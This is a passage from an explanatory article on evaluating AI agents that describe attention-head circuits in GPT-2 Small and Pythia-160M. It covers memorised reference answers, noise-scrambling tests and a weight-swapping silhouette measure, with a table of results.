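These were short factual answers, and a judge is less likely to have firm beliefs about an obscure attention head. A judge that follows the reference reproduces its errors, but if the judge overrules the reference, its score no longer measures agreement with it. Asking the judge separately whether the reference looks wrong would at least show the evaluator which items to recheck.

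### Remembering the circuit

The circuit GPT-2 Small uses to name the recipient is one of the best known in the field, and research on it has been public since 2022. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe this circuit from memory, without web access or experiments. The answer they published places 16 of the 18 heads in the right group and leaves out the other two, the negative name movers.

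GPT-5, the judge, recalled less. It labeled six of the 18 heads correctly, but it described two heads that detect repeated names as previous-token heads. It also described head 10.7 as suppressing the giver's name, while in the published account that head mostly works against the right answer. If GPT-5 relied on this recall when judging, it would sometimes use incorrect information.

The judge could also rely on memory and skip the comparison. The agent's summary for head 9.9 opens with the head's layer and number. If the judge sees these numbers and has memorized that head 9.9 is a name mover, it can choose the right description without reading further. Removing the numbers would be an easy precaution.

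None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its results were imperfect even though it could recite most of the answers. One explanation from the simpler system did call head 9.9 a "name mover", but an evaluator who looked only for published terms would have found little else.

A model can also guess well without remembering anything. Claude didn't recognise the circuit for recalling what is in a box, but when asked how such a circuit would have to work, it proposed that some heads link objects to boxes and later heads retrieve the right object. This broadly agrees with the published account. With only four descriptions to choose from, a sensible guess could earn a lot of credit.

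To see how far the agent relied on its experiments, the team scrambled the results of its tools. They mixed each true result with a randomly shuffled version of it:

(1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the true results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Accuracy on the recipient circuit dropped sharply for both the agent and the simpler system once α exceeded 0.7, so neither was just reciting the published answer.

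Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. The systems may have relied on memory, or they may have found the pattern despite the noise. Suppose the true result gives the recipient's name a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, the name still has about 0.27, while the shuffle gives some random word about 0.63. The random word changes from one result to the next, but the recipient's name keeps appearing, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

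The drop at high noise doesn't rule out help from memory either. The agent may use its memory to interpret clean results but set it aside when the results contradict it, because its instructions tell it to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A sharper test would give the agent one head's results labeled with another head's number. If it described the head that the number belongs to, it would be relying on memory rather than on the results. The experiment also tested only the systems that write explanations, so it can't show whether GPT-5's memory affected its verdicts.

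The risk has probably grown since then. The appendix to *Pitfalls* prints the components and descriptions of all six circuits, so the full set of reference answers could be in a judge's training data. Circuits built from known programs, such as those in AgenticInterpBench, carry less of this risk because they cover many tasks that no earlier paper had analysed.

### Swapping weights instead of comparing texts

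Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither a reference nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the network predicts. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it reads (the KQ circuit) and another that determines what it writes (the OV circuit). The procedure has five steps:

1. Take two heads from the circuit and exchange their KQ weights.
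2. Run the network on 40 examples and measure how far its predictions for the next word have moved.
3. Restore the network, exchange the OV weights instead, and measure again.
4. Average the two results to get the distance between the heads, and repeat this for every pair.
5. Check whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups.

The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

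dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose the network originally gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and exchanging the KQ weights changes this to 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.091 and its square root is 0.30. If exchanging the OV weights changes nothing, the distance between the two heads is 0.15.

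Exchanging the two sets separately matters for heads in the same layer. The network adds up their outputs, so exchanging two heads completely would have no effect, however different they were, but exchanging only one set combines one head's reading with the other's writing.

The last step uses the silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

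(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the head scores 0.5. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means that heads are closer to another group than to their own.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Simpler system, average | Simpler system, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
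| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The end-year circuit isn't in the table because all eight of its attention heads belong to one group, so there is no other group to compare them with.

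Random groups score below zero because b is the distance to the nearest other group. The experts' groups score higher than random ones on all five circuits, so the measure does pick up something the experts also saw. But the experts' best score is only 0.21 out of a maximum of 1, and their score for coloured objects is almost zero. The agent's best run scored higher than the experts on three circuits. The agent may have found better groups, but picking the best of many runs also favours lucky ones.

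The team also checked whether runs with higher silhouette scores agreed better with the experts' groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the recipient circuit in GPT-2 Small but only 0.03 for the same task in Pythia-160M. The other three correlations were between 0.32 and 0.51. Choosing the run with the best silhouette score would therefore help on some circuits but not others.

A small distance doesn't always mean a shared function. Any two heads that hardly affect the output will seem interchangeable. Networks can also compensate for damage, which could make a harmful swap look harmless. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the three name movers in GPT-2 Small, later heads partly made up for the loss. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the repair, because they no longer had a copied name to suppress.

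The result also depends on the kind of swap. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two tests on whole layers: exchanging a pair of layers and copying one over the other. In every pair tested, exchanging the layers changed the output no more than copying did, presumably because both layers remain in the network. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the two tests disagreed about which layers were safe to remove. Haklay's team exchanges weights, so their distances may make heads look more alike than copying would.

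Even a perfect distance would test only the groups, not their descriptions. Swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the previous-token heads in the recipient circuit would make both false, but the experts' groups would still have a silhouette score of 0.21. The circuit for objects in boxes may be a milder case. The experts' groups score 0.17 there, far above either system's, even though most of the "value fetchers" usually attend to something other than the right object. The experts may have grouped the right heads together but described many of them wrongly.
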